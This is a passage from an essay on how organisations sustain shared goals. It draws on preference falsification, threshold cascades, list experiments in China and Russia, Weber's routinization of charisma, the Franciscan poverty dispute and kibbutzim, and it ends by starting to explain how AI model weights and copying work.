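Solnick's comparison with China suggests that the Party may not need its officials to share its goals. China gave local officials even more freedom than the Soviet Union did, but its hierarchy survived. He attributes this to the centre's ability to keep monitoring officials and its reputation for punishing those who disobeyed. New forms of ownership, which mixed public and private, also gave officials less reason to steal state assets. His explanation does not depend on officials believing in communism. If Cheek is right that most officials had stopped believing in the doctrine by the 2000s, China's government kept functioning for years afterwards.

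This is a strong argument about cohesion. If promotion depends on building a road, an official who wants only the promotion will build it, and so will a colleague who wants to help the villagers. The Party can also check whether a road was built much more easily than it can check what an official believes. However, two countries are a small sample. China's economy was also growing fast while the Soviet economy was failing, so Chinese officials had more to gain by staying.

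Incentives also work only on what superiors can see. If superiors count kilometres of road, an ambitious official may build a road that falls apart after two winters, while an official who cares about the villagers will take care over the drainage. Shared goals are most useful in work that is hard to inspect.

Incentives also require someone to apply them honestly. Chinese discipline bodies punished 3,763 of their own staff in 2025, according to *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025* (Yang, 2026). The Party expects inspectors to study too. Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* (2026) quotes the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection's account of how its leaders studied the fifth volume of Xi's writings and had the whole discipline system study theory. Inspectors can watch other inspectors,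 but the top leaders have nobody above them to watch what they do. In the Soviet Union, the leaders themselves loosened control, and officials who had obeyed mainly because of rewards and punishments then had little reason to continue.

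## Hidden dissent in populations that appear united

Soviet officials who had seemed loyal for decades took state property once the Party could no longer punish them. Whole populations can surprise their rulers in the same way. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains such surprises by preference falsification, which means publicly misrepresenting what one privately wants.

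### What people weigh before they speak

Kuran calls the position a person would take in a secret ballot their private preference, and the position they express openly their public preference. When people choose a public preference, they weigh how others will reward or punish them for it against the integrity they would lose by misrepresenting their views. The more supporters a side already has, the greater the rewards for joining it. Kuran leaves out any benefit from a change of government itself, since one person's voice has almost no effect on who rules.

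A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose a share *S* of the population publicly supports the opposition. Siding with the opposition earns a person 10*S* points, siding with the government earns 10(1 − *S*), and lying costs *c*. Someone who privately wants change will say so when

10*S* > 10(1 − *S*) − *c*,

which means when *S* is above 0.5 − *c*/20. For someone who privately prefers the government, joining the opposition is the lie, so *S* has to be above 0.5 + *c*/20. This tipping point is the person's threshold, the share of others who must act before he or she does.

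| Person | Privately prefers | Cost of lying (*c*) | Joins the opposition once its share passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | Change | 8 | 10% |
| Karl | Change | 2 | 40% |
| Lutz | The government | 2 | 60% |
| Marie | The government | 8 | 90% |

If nobody expects any opposition, all four publicly support the government, though only Lutz and Marie mean it. They all publicly support the opposition if everyone expects it to win easily, but then only Jana and Karl are sincere. Karl and Lutz want opposite things, yet Karl's threshold is closer to Lutz's than to Jana's. The model also explains why some of the Shah's supporters stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen, since they, like Marie, would have found it hardest to pretend to support the opposition.

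### How one person can decide what a crowd does

Kuran built on an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who explained it with an imaginary riot in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. There are now two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins as well, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

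If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. As Granovetter points out, newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

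In general, if *r* is the share of people who have joined so far and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*, then

*r*(next) = *F*(*r*(now)),

and the process stops when the two sides are equal. Granovetter also applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If their standard deviation is 12.2 points, the riot stops at about 5% of the crowd. If it is 12.3, nearly everyone joins. A crowd with slightly less agreement among its members can therefore end up looking much more united.

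Similar private opinions can produce either public unity or revolt, depending on how much opposition people expect. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government as long as people expect fewer than 20% to oppose it. If they come to expect more, public opposition grows until it is unanimous, even though nobody's private preference has changed.

Small changes in thresholds may matter less in real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes cascades less sensitive to such changes. In the second crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join one rioter on impulse, and the riot would continue.

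A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand. After a revolution, a theorist can always find thresholds that would have produced it, and if nothing happens, the theorist can say there was a gap in the thresholds. The model is therefore better for explaining why revolutions surprise people than for predicting one. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that commentators lost important things when they moved from Granovetter's crowd to theories of the Arab Spring.

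### East Germany in 1989

In May 1989 East Germany's rulers announced that almost 99% of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. Activists who watched the counting found evidence of fraud. That September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left. In Leipzig, people at the Monday peace prayers in the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church, began to march afterwards. By common estimates, several thousand marched on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and around 300,000 by the end of the month. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In March 1990 the renamed ruling party won 16% of the vote in a free election.

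This looks very much like a cascade. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready on 9 October, and many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. The authorities held back, and the next march was much larger. With each peaceful Monday, people who had stayed at home learned that many others shared their views and that marching was safer than they had thought. Kuran later applied his theory to Eastern Europe and argued that its people had misled even one another about how many of them wanted change.

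The secret ballot of 1990 is the closest thing to a measurement of what Kuran calls private preferences, but it came ten months after the official result, and people may have changed their minds in between. Confidential surveys by the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig suggest that many had changed their minds even earlier. About half of apprentices strongly identified with the state in 1985, but fewer than a fifth did by October 1988. So the apparent unity of 1989 concealed some opinions that were only a few years old. Kuran's theory allows for this, since he thinks a change in private preferences can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. The surveys support the claim that such a change can prepare a revolution, because identification with the state had collapsed a year before the marches grew.

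The marches may also have changed people's minds, as well as making it safe to say what they already thought. Kuran treats private preferences as fixed during a cascade. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues gave survey respondents in Russia different information about how popular Vladimir Putin was. This significantly affected whether they supported him, and further tests suggested that the changes were sincere. If East Germans reacted the same way, some of those who marched in late October would have voted for the government in a secret ballot in August.

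Soviet policy mattered. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks. In the model, his restraint lowers everyone's threshold at once by reducing the expected penalty. The change in policy explains why a revolution could succeed in 1989 and not in 1983, but not why turnout in one city grew more than tenfold in a few weeks, when Soviet policy hardly changed.

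Organization explains less of the turnout than one might expect. The churches gave people a place to meet, and the opposition group New Forum gave them a name to chant, but New Forum was only a few weeks old when the marches grew large. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed Leipzig residents for *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) and found that people had mostly gone to the marches with friends or alone, rather than because an organization had mobilized them. People who remember a successful revolution may exaggerate their own initiative, but it would have been hard for such a small, new group to bring out 70,000 people. Because of the prayers, everyone knew where and when to turn up without anyone having to announce a demonstration.

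These explanations fit together fairly well. Opinion changed first, Soviet restraint made protest less dangerous, the prayers gave people a time and place to gather, and the cascade explains the speed. The evidence doesn't show how many marchers had been hiding their views and how many had only just formed them.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers can try to measure hidden opinions without waiting for a revolution to reveal them. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

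Suppose researchers want to know how many of a town's residents support the mayor, whom nobody dares to criticize. They randomly divide 2,000 residents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and agrees with 1.40 of them on average. The second group sees the same three plus "I support the mayor", and agrees with 2.00 on average. Because the groups were chosen randomly, the difference of 0.60 can be attributed to the extra statement, which means about 60% of residents support the mayor. If 85% say they do when asked directly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

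The method protects people by adding noise, which makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%, whereas 2,000 direct answers would give a margin of less than two points either way. The protection is also incomplete, because anyone in the second group who agrees with nothing reveals that he doesn't support the mayor. A cautious critic might therefore say "one" instead.

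Inattention causes a different error. Suppose nobody in the town lies, but one person in five loses count on the longer list and leaves out a statement. The second group's average falls to 1.80, and estimated support falls to 40%. The researchers would then mistake these miscounts for widespread fear.

### What list experiments have found in China

More than 90% of people in China typically tell survey interviewers that they trust the central government. Nearly all list experiments on this question have produced lower figures. According to Hickel's *Support for government in China*, the list experiment in Robinson and Tannenberg's (2019) online survey put confidence in the national government at 66%. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that this estimate was 25 points lower than the direct answers, so about 91% must have expressed confidence when asked directly.

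Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020, and a similar number that November, about their support for Xi Jinping and the political system. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people in 2018 and asked separately about the central government, local government and the recent removal of presidential term limits. They also describe an earlier face-to-face survey by Wenfang Tang.

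| Study | Question | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–2013 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Confidence in the national government | About 91% | 66% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Removal of the term limit, without neutral answers | 59.6% | About 37% |
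| Carter, Carter and Schick, June 2020 | Support for Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, June 2020 | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

Carter, Carter and Schick also asked about protest. Of the 64% who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as their reason, or about 5% of everyone surveyed. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of people from protesting.

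Even on these figures, most people trusted the central government and supported Xi. Fear may not explain the whole gap. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government, so some respondents may have praised it out of politeness.

### Whether the lists understate support

The most damaging objection to these results comes from Russia. In a January 2015 survey reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), people supported an average of 1.11 politicians from a list of three, and 1.92 when the list also included Putin. The difference implied 81% support for Putin, close to the 86% found by asking directly. By 2021 the gap between the two estimates had widened to about 20 points, which might seem to show that Russians had become more afraid.

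But the researchers had also run placebo experiments, in which the extra name was someone Russians could safely like or dislike. These included the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Fidel Castro, and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate for president.

| Extra name, 2021 | Asked directly | By list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin (June, two lists) | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
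| Brezhnev (June) | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Castro (March) | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Grudinin (June) | 30% | 18% | 12 |

Russians had little reason to lie about Castro, yet the list lowered estimates of his support by as much as Putin's. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as lists get longer. For the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had just gone to prison, lists and direct questions produced similar estimates. Fear is therefore an unlikely explanation for the other gaps, since Russians would have to be afraid to admit disliking Brezhnev but willing to admit liking Navalny. The researchers concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as polls suggested, though they couldn't rule out that some respondents hid their real views.

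Deflation of this size would account for most or all of the gap in nearly every Chinese study. Nicholson and Huang checked whether too many people had agreed with every statement or with none, and found no sign of it, but this check doesn't detect people who lose count. Their comparison of central and local government doesn't rule out miscounting either. They used the same four harmless items for both, so simple miscounting should have lowered both figures about equally. Instead the gap was 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 for local government. But the confidence interval for trust in local government extends below 50%, at least 17 points under the estimate, so a difference of eight points could easily be chance.

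Carter, Carter and Schick worry about the opposite error, that true support could be lower than their estimates because people who suspect online surveillance may not trust even a list. Both problems could affect the same survey. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some Chinese citizens overstate their support, but it is very uncertain by how much. Researchers could reduce that uncertainty by including a Chinese equivalent of Castro.

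### A purge in the middle of a survey

Researchers used a political shock in Shanghai to study falsification without lists. In September 2006 the Party dismissed Chen Liangyu, the city's Party secretary, in a corruption scandal. A nationwide survey was under way, so some Shanghai residents answered before the purge and others after it. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, built separate measures of expressed and actual support. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose dramatically, while actual support fell.

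The two measures diverged, as one would expect if the purge made people like the authorities less but fear saying so more. Both measures should have risen if the purge had only impressed people, and both should have fallen if it had disgusted them without frightening them. Falsification was strongest among people who had other sources of information but were vulnerable to political punishment.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers inferred actual support from other answers in the survey. The people interviewed later may also have differed from those interviewed earlier, for example because they were harder to find at home. But artificial deflation can't explain the result, because respondents didn't have to count anything.

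### Conformity without hidden opposition

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, doubts that Soviet citizens hid a true opinion behind a false one. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), he argues that after Stalin's death nobody had the authority to define correct doctrine. Speechwriters avoided risk by copying earlier speeches, and official language became so fixed that its literal meaning hardly mattered.

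At meetings of the Komsomol youth league, members raised their hands for resolutions they hadn't listened to. In Yurchak's account, this let the meeting finish and marked them as normal members, who could then get on with things they cared about. He doesn't treat it as lying, because a raised hand made no claim about the resolution. One Komsomol secretary, Andrei, rushed through the pointless paperwork, took pride in the work he thought useful, and loved Western rock music. He also believed in communist ideals. Many of his contemporaries valued education, friendship and equality, and found dissidents as odd as zealous activists.

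Kuran would ask how Andrei would have voted in a secret ballot. Andrei might have voted for the Party, or he might never have thought about it. If most people were like him, the Soviet Union had few secret opponents waiting for a signal. Yurchak thinks Gorbachev's reforms broke the ritual by inviting people to discuss what the official words meant. The collapse astonished Soviet citizens, who then found they had somehow been ready for it.

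Yurchak used interviews from the 1990s, when people already knew the Soviet Union had collapsed, but also private diaries and letters from the Soviet period. Most of his subjects were educated people in Russian cities, and his account fits them better than it would fit Lithuanians, many of whom plainly wanted the Soviet Union out of their country. Kuran and Yurchak could therefore both be right about different people, just as some of the engineers who performed enthusiasm at Tech may have been cynics and others believers.

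This makes the Chinese results harder to interpret. A list can show that someone did not count "I support" among his answers, but not whether he was opposed or indifferent. Among people who told Nicholson and Huang that they neither supported nor opposed removing the term limit, the list suggested that 44% supported it. The researchers read most of the neutral answers as tacit opposition, but some of those people may have had no opinion.

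### From citizens to chosen members

These surveys and marches involved citizens, most of whom never chose their government and could not easily leave the country. A religious order or a special-forces unit accepts only people who apply, and lets many of them leave. Members who disagree have less reason to stay and pretend, at least while leaving is easy. Kuran's theory should therefore apply better to the Party at Yan'an, where leaving could look like desertion, than to a novitiate.

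Party members also have more to lose than ordinary citizens. In Shanghai, the people most exposed to political punishment hid their views the most, and Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government while people with low incomes did not. An official whose salary, flat and friends all depend on the Party is more exposed than almost anyone. His public loyalty may be weaker evidence of his real views than a shopkeeper's is, even if he is more likely to be sincere.

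The little direct evidence on members suggests that selection makes a moderate difference. In the list experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick, Communist Party members were about 10 points more supportive than other people. If 65% to 70% of non-members supported Xi, about a fifth to a quarter of members did not, unless respondents miscounted the items on their lists. In East Germany, the ruling party had about 2.3 million members at the start of 1989, and its successor had fewer than 300,000 by the end of 1990. Many had presumably joined for their careers and left when membership no longer helped. Others may have believed in the party until they learned how its leaders had lived.

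Cascades may also work differently in small groups, where people respond to who has acted as well as to how many have. The departures from Sampson's novitiate may have been a cascade, with each one pushing the next man past his threshold, or the novices may have been following Brother Gregory. Sampson would have had to ask each novice beforehand whose departure would make him leave to tell the two explanations apart.

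## How founding commitment weakens across generations

If Sampson's novices left because Brother Gregory had gone, they were attached to him personally, and a movement held together by attachment to one person is at risk when that person dies. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of what happens next in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*.

### Why charisma turns into offices and salaries

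Weber called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they believe he has exceptional powers or qualities. The definition depends only on the followers' belief, so Weber included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. A charismatic leader is likely to lose his authority if he fails for long enough, and above all if his followers stop benefiting.

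In the pure form of charismatic authority, the leader has disciples rather than officials. He calls them personally, and they have no salary, career or fixed duties. They live together on gifts or plunder, and he decides each case afresh instead of applying rules.

Weber thought that authority based on a leader's charisma could not last in its original form. When the leader dies, his followers want the community to continue, and his closest helpers want it even more because their position depends on it. They also want families and a secure place in society. Only a small group will live purely for the cause, so the rest have to make a living from it or the movement falls apart. A large organization also needs settled procedures and a steady income, which gifts and plunder can't provide. Weber called the resulting change the routinization of charisma.

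The same change affects how people join. A founder can pick anyone he likes, but his disciples later set up training and tests, among which Weber counted all novitiates. Weber thought charisma could be awakened and tested but never taught. Unlike the founder, a successor who owes his position to the disciples cannot ignore these entry requirements.

Weber admitted that the pure form hardly ever occurs in history. This makes his theory hard to refute, because a defender can always describe a case that doesn't fit as a mixture.

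### How a movement replaces its founder

Weber listed six ways of finding a successor. The examples here are his.

| Method | Example | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a person with the right signs | The Dalai Lama | The belief that the leader is extraordinary | Tradition fixes the signs, so personal gifts matter less |
| Using an oracle, lots or another form of revelation | King Saul, according to tradition | The belief that a higher power chose | People trust the technique more than the leader |
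| The leader names a successor | Roman dictators | The leader's own judgment | The successor's authority comes from the act of naming |
| The closest followers name one and the community accepts him | Early bishops and popes | The duty to find the right person, even against the majority | Following the correct procedure gradually becomes enough |
| Inheritance | Hereditary monarchs | A tie to the founder's family | The heir may have no charisma at all |
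| Passing on charisma by ritual | The consecration of priests | Powers that survive any one holder | The holder's personal qualities no longer matter |

A founder who names his successor has the best chance of finding someone who shares his goals, because he knows the candidates, but he can do this only once. Inheritance and ritual can supply leaders indefinitely, but neither depends on the new leader's goals. The sociologist William Swatos notes that a sacred office makes its holder's acts sacred, generally regardless of his moral character. The Donatists, a Christian movement in Roman North Africa, rejected this idea and refused sacraments from clergy who had betrayed the faith under persecution.

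### Four causes of decline

A movement can seem to lose its founding commitment for several reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits with different motives | People join for a salary or a good name, or because they were born into the group | New members already differ from the founders on the day they arrive |
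| Imperfect teaching | Recruits want to learn the goal but absorb a slightly different version | Keen recruits end up differing from their teachers, even though conditions and rewards are unchanged |
| Changed circumstances | The same goal calls for different conduct or becomes more costly | Old and new members change their conduct at the same time |
| Interest in security and rank | Members acquire homes, incomes and posts that they want to protect | Those with the most to lose change the most, often after a promotion |

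When circumstances change, members may behave differently but keep the same goals. If the housing charity's founders slept on the office floor in its first winter and its staff now go home at six, the staff may still want to house families just as much as the founders did.

### How small errors in teaching add up

Suppose every monk teaches one novice, who later teaches another. Score each person's goals on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that novices' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with their teachers'. If *G*<sub>*n*</sub> is the score in generation *n*, then

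*G*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.9*G*<sub>*n*</sub> + *E*,

where *E* is whatever the novice did not get from his teacher. It has a variance of 0.19 and is unrelated to anything earlier. The correlation with the founding generation after *n* steps is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.81 after two generations, 0.59 after five and about 0.35 after ten. By then the founders' goals explain only about 12% of the variation in their successors' (0.35²). If a founder's desire for poverty was two standard deviations above average, the expected score of the tenth person after him would be only 0.7 above it.

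People in this example might not notice the change, because each generation's novices closely resemble their teachers. The variance also stays at 1 (0.81 + 0.19), so members of the tenth generation agree with one another as much as the founders did.

The 0.9 figure and the absence of any correction are both assumptions. Novices who learn from several teachers may avoid one teacher's peculiarities, but not the mistakes that all the teachers share. Copying an AI model's weights exactly avoids this kind of loss.

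### The Franciscan dispute over poverty

Francis of Assisi founded the Order of Friars Minor, or Franciscans, in Italy in the early thirteenth century. The pope approved its Rule in 1223. Christianity Today's *From the Later Rule* reproduces passages from it that soon caused bitter controversy. The Rule forbids friars to receive money, even through an intermediary, or to acquire a house, a place or anything else.

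Three years later, near death, Francis of Assisi recalled in *The Testament of St Francis* that the first brothers gave all they had to the poor and were content with one patched tunic. He told the friars to refuse any church or dwelling that didn't fit their promise of poverty. He forbade them to ask the papal court for letters, even to protect themselves from persecution. He also told them to understand the Rule "simply and without gloss", meaning without anyone adding an interpretation.

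But Francis also commanded obedience. He called himself a captive in the hands of the order's General Minister. He ordered that friars who changed the prescribed prayers be sent under guard to the Cardinal of Ostia, the order's official protector. That cardinal, Ugolino, became Pope Gregory IX in 1227, and in 1230 the order's ministers asked him whether the Testament bound them.

Gregory IX ruled in *Quo elongati* that Francis's last instructions did not bind the friars. Francis could not bind them all without their consent, especially that of the ministers, and he could not bind his successor because an equal has no authority over an equal. Gregory was treating Francis as one holder of an office among others, which is routinization in Weber's sense. To support the ruling, Gregory also said that he knew Francis's intentions through their long friendship and had been at his side when he wrote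 the Rule.

Gregory then explained how friars could get what they needed without breaking the Rule. Suppose a friar needs a blanket:

1. He points out a person who can handle the payment.
2. A donor gives that person the money.
3. The person pays the weaver, acting legally for the donor and not for the friars.
4. If the money is for other needs that are about to arise, he may leave it with a "spiritual friend" of the friars, and they can turn to this friend for help.

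A friar could get a blanket without handling money. Gregory also let the friars use books and equipment that neither they nor the order owned. Later popes took ownership of the goods people gave the friars.

Franciscan friars vowed to own nothing, but a man who owns nothing can still live well if he may use whatever he likes. The friars argued over whether their vow also required "poor use", meaning that they had to use little. The stricter party became known as the Spirituals, and the order's leaders and their supporters as the Community. *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* (Kilcullen and Scott, 1996) translates a bull of 1312 in which Pope Clement V considered the quarrel. The bull lists complaints that some convents lived entirely on annual revenues, sold wine from great vineyards, stored enough grain to avoid begging for the rest of the year, and built churches fit for magnates.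 The order's leaders denied that all or most of this happened and said they punished offenders.

Clement forbade the revenues, the commercial vineyards and the excessive buildings. He let friars store food only when experience made it very likely that they could not otherwise find what they needed, and he left that judgment to local superiors. In the dispute over poor use, he ruled that friars had to observe the restrictions in the Rule, and that it was rash to call either side's view heretical.

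Pope John XXII was less patient, and in 1317 he summoned a group of Spirituals from southern France to Avignon, where they had to renounce their views or face punishment. Trombley (2024), in *Olivi, the Beguins, and the Blurred Boundaries of Academic and Popular Heresy*, describes how four of them refused to give up their views on poverty or their ragged, patched habits. An inquisitor condemned them in a cemetery in Marseille on 7 May 1318, and they were burned at the stake. Trombley also warns against dividing the friars neatly into two parties, because their opinions varied widely.

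### How both sides could claim to follow Francis

According to *Poverty Controversy*, an encyclopedia article, the Spirituals considered Francis's life and last wishes binding, and poverty the summit of perfection. The popes appealed to Francis too. Pope Clement argued that Francis could hardly have wanted barns, since he told his friars to rely on God, who feeds the birds. Clement used the same kind of argument to relax a demand, reasoning that Francis couldn't have meant to impose all the Gospel's counsels because he had put only some of them in the Rule.

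The Community could also cite Francis's demand for obedience. A friar whose superior told him in 1317 to take off his patched habit could not follow the Testament on both poverty and obedience. While Francis was alive, he could settle such conflicts. After his death, friars who were each fully loyal to part of what he wanted could still be enemies.

Imperfect teaching therefore explains less of the dispute than one might expect. The four friars at Marseille could die for Francis's strictest demands more than ninety years after his death because they could still read them. The trouble also began too early to have come from a slow drift between generations. Friars reached England in 1224, while Francis was alive, and they seem to have worried about debt from the beginning, according to a summary of a study by Felice Accrocca on Capdox, a Capuchin website.

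Changed circumstances explain more of the weakening. Burr's *The Spiritual Franciscans* traces how the friars' way of life began to change as the Church called on them to be bishops, professors and inquisitors. Even a friar committed to poverty needed books and somewhere to keep them if he was a professor. But these posts also brought rank, so a friar who defended the new arrangements may have been protecting his work, his position or both.

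The order's leaders cared about more than comfort. In 1322 John XXII gave up the papacy's ownership of most of the goods the friars used, which threatened their claim to own nothing. The next year, in *Quum inter nonnullos*, he declared it heretical to say that Christ and his disciples had owned nothing. Michael of Cesena, the General Minister who had helped suppress the Spirituals, opposed him and fled Avignon in 1328. Michael was defending the order's prestige as well as its beliefs, but he would have submitted if he had cared mainly about security.

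### Belief and incentives in the Israeli kibbutz

Belief is easier to separate from self-interest in the Israeli kibbutzim, because researchers have data on who joined and who left. These communities, the first founded in 1910, held property in common and shared income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky explains in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* why economists would expect this to fail. The most able members can earn more elsewhere, the least able have the most to gain by joining, and everyone is tempted to let others do the work. Yet a century later there were still 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members.

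Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* describes kibbutz founders as idealists, and people born into a kibbutz as less zealous and more concerned with practical matters. Those born there had not chosen to join, so their commitment was never tested at entry. The founders were also too young to know whether they would contribute more than they needed, so equal sharing insured them against turning out to be poor earners. It may therefore have suited their interests as well as their ideals. Their grandchildren could better predict what they would earn outside the kibbutz.

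Members had no private property and could not take a share of the kibbutz with them if they left. This helped to keep able people in until a financial crisis in the late 1980s, which reduced the wealth of some kibbutzim much more than others. Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, used this difference to test whether fading belief alone explained why members left and kibbutzim abandoned equal sharing. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more equality, which fading belief alone would not explain. The most productive people were the most likely to leave. Ideology also helped to sustain equality. By about 2010, roughly seven in ten kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay.

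Belief and wealth could work together to keep an able member in a kibbutz. Suppose moving to the city is worth 80 points to her. She stays if her belief in equality and her share of the kibbutz's wealth, which she would lose by leaving, are together worth more than 80 points.

| Member | Belief | Wealth before the crisis | Before | Wealth after the crisis | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 60 | 50 | 110, stays | 30 | 90, stays |
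| Granddaughter | 40 | 50 | 90, stays | 30 | 70, leaves |

The granddaughter would have stayed if she had been as committed as the founder, or if the kibbutz had kept its money. An observer in 1990 might have blamed her departure entirely on the financial crisis.

This evidence is limited because the crisis did not strike at random. A kibbutz's losses depended partly on how much it had borrowed, and a well-run kibbutz may have had more committed members to begin with. The Bank of Israel published a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* that notes the data come from 1983 to 1995 and advises caution in generalizing to a longer period.

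Migration also changed who lived on a kibbutz. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that people who joined had earned less beforehand than those who did not, and that members who left were better educated than those who stayed. The remaining members therefore had more to gain from equal sharing. They may have agreed about it more than the founders did, though for less idealistic reasons. Meanwhile, the able members whose earnings could have funded it were leaving.

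### How reformers restored strict practice

Commitment can also recover. In 1098 some monks left the abbey of Molesme in Burgundy to follow the Rule of Benedict more strictly at Cîteaux. Their order, the Cistercians, held a yearly meeting of abbots, and each abbot regularly visited the abbeys his own house had founded. The Cistercians later grew rich too. In the 1660s Armand-Jean de Rancé brought back silence and manual labour at La Trappe, a lax Cistercian abbey that gave the Trappists their name.

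Franciscans had a similar revival in the 1520s, when friars who wanted stricter poverty founded the Capuchins. The Capuchins' 1925 constitutions require all brothers to observe the Testament, which Gregory had declared not binding, and treat it as the main explanation of the Rule.

A written text can correct drift because each generation can consult the founder as well as its teachers. In the earlier calculation, suppose novices now take slightly less from their teachers and a little directly from the founder's text:

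*G*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 0.8*G*<sub>*n*</sub> + 0.1*G*<sub>0</sub> + *E*,

where *G*<sub>0</sub> is the founder's score and *E* again keeps the variance at 1.

| Generations after the founder | Correlation with the founder, teachers only | Correlation with the founder, teachers and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The text has only a small influence on each novice, but it stops the correlation with the founder from falling below 0.5. Novices end up slightly less like their teachers (a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.9) and much more like the founder.

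People still have to interpret the text. Rancé thought scholarship distracted monks from their proper life of penance, while Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine historian, defended study as part of the monastic tradition. Both claimed Benedict's support. Going back to the sources also doesn't always restore strictness, as the departures from Catholic orders after the Second Vatican Council suggest.

Many reforms also worked by selection. If the only 20 strict monks in an abbey of 100 leave to found a new one, the new house is entirely strict and the old one has no strict members left. The new house can attract candidates who want a hard life. An early Capuchin commentary on the Rule, available on Capdox, treats giving up one's property as a way to tell whether one has a vocation. That requirement would discourage anyone looking for a comfortable living.

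Katja Rost and colleagues (2010), in *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys*, studied all the Benedictine abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys survived for almost 500 years on average, and only about a quarter closed because of failures in how their members ran them. Because the study included abbeys that had closed, survivorship bias can't explain the result. But an abbey could survive for centuries by living comfortably off its rents, so its age doesn't show that its monks still shared Benedict's goals.

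### Whether routinization destroys a goal or preserves it

Weber's argument implies that a movement that does not routinize usually dies out. The Spiritual Franciscans are a poor test of this because inquisitors suppressed them before anyone could see whether they would last.

An organization can give up its founders' way of living and still achieve the results they wanted, but sometimes that way of living was itself a goal. The housing charity can pay its staff and house more families than its unpaid founders did. Franciscans could likewise preach to more people once they had houses and books, and the study on Capdox concludes that Gregory's letter prepared the order for a leading role in medieval society. But poverty was one of Francis's goals, and every secure supply of food or clothing reduced it. Equal sharing was also a goal for the kibbutz founders. Introducing unequal pay may have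 saved a kibbutz, but it gave up part of what its founders had wanted.

Weber used one name for two changes. Followers acquire rules, and they also acquire incomes and positions worth protecting. The Cistercian visits and the Capuchin constitutions suggest that rules can help keep a demanding goal alive. Some rules even work against the desire for rank. The ban on Jesuits holding church office, for example, gives an ambitious man less reason to join, because he can't expect to become a bishop. Weber saw this ban as a planned version of the early disciples' way of life.

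Such a rule works only if members accept its purpose. The Franciscan Rule just as plainly banned friars from receiving money, even through an intermediary. Seven years later, the pope allowed them to send someone else to pay.

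## What copying a model's weights makes identical

Novices and recruits learn an organization's goals from teachers, texts and one another, and each learns something slightly different. A company can copy its AI model just by duplicating a file.

### Weights, instances and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers, then multiplies and adds them using its weights (a large model has billions). The result is a probability for every token it could produce next. The program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

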